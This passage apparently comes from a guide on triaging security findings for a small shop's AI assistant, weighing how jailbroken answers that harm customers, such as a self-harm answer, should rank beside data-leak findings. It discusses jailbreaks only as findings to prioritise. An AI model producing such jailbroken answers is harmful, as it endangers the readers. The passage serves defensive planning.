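One reply is that attack paths are for security findings, and that specialists should judge harmful content separately. Another is that the map should include people as targets. An arrow would then lead from the assistant to the customers who read its answers, and the same jailbreak would rank higher in a public chatbot for teenagers than in a tool for a few trained employees. The map still couldn't show how dangerous an answer was, so someone would have to read the answer.

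A separate list is more practical for the kitchen shop, as long as someone has time to work on it. If the shop's two engineers always start with the findings that lead to customer data, they may never get to the one about self-harm. The shop could avoid this by reserving some of their time for harmful content and fixing the most dangerous answers immediately.
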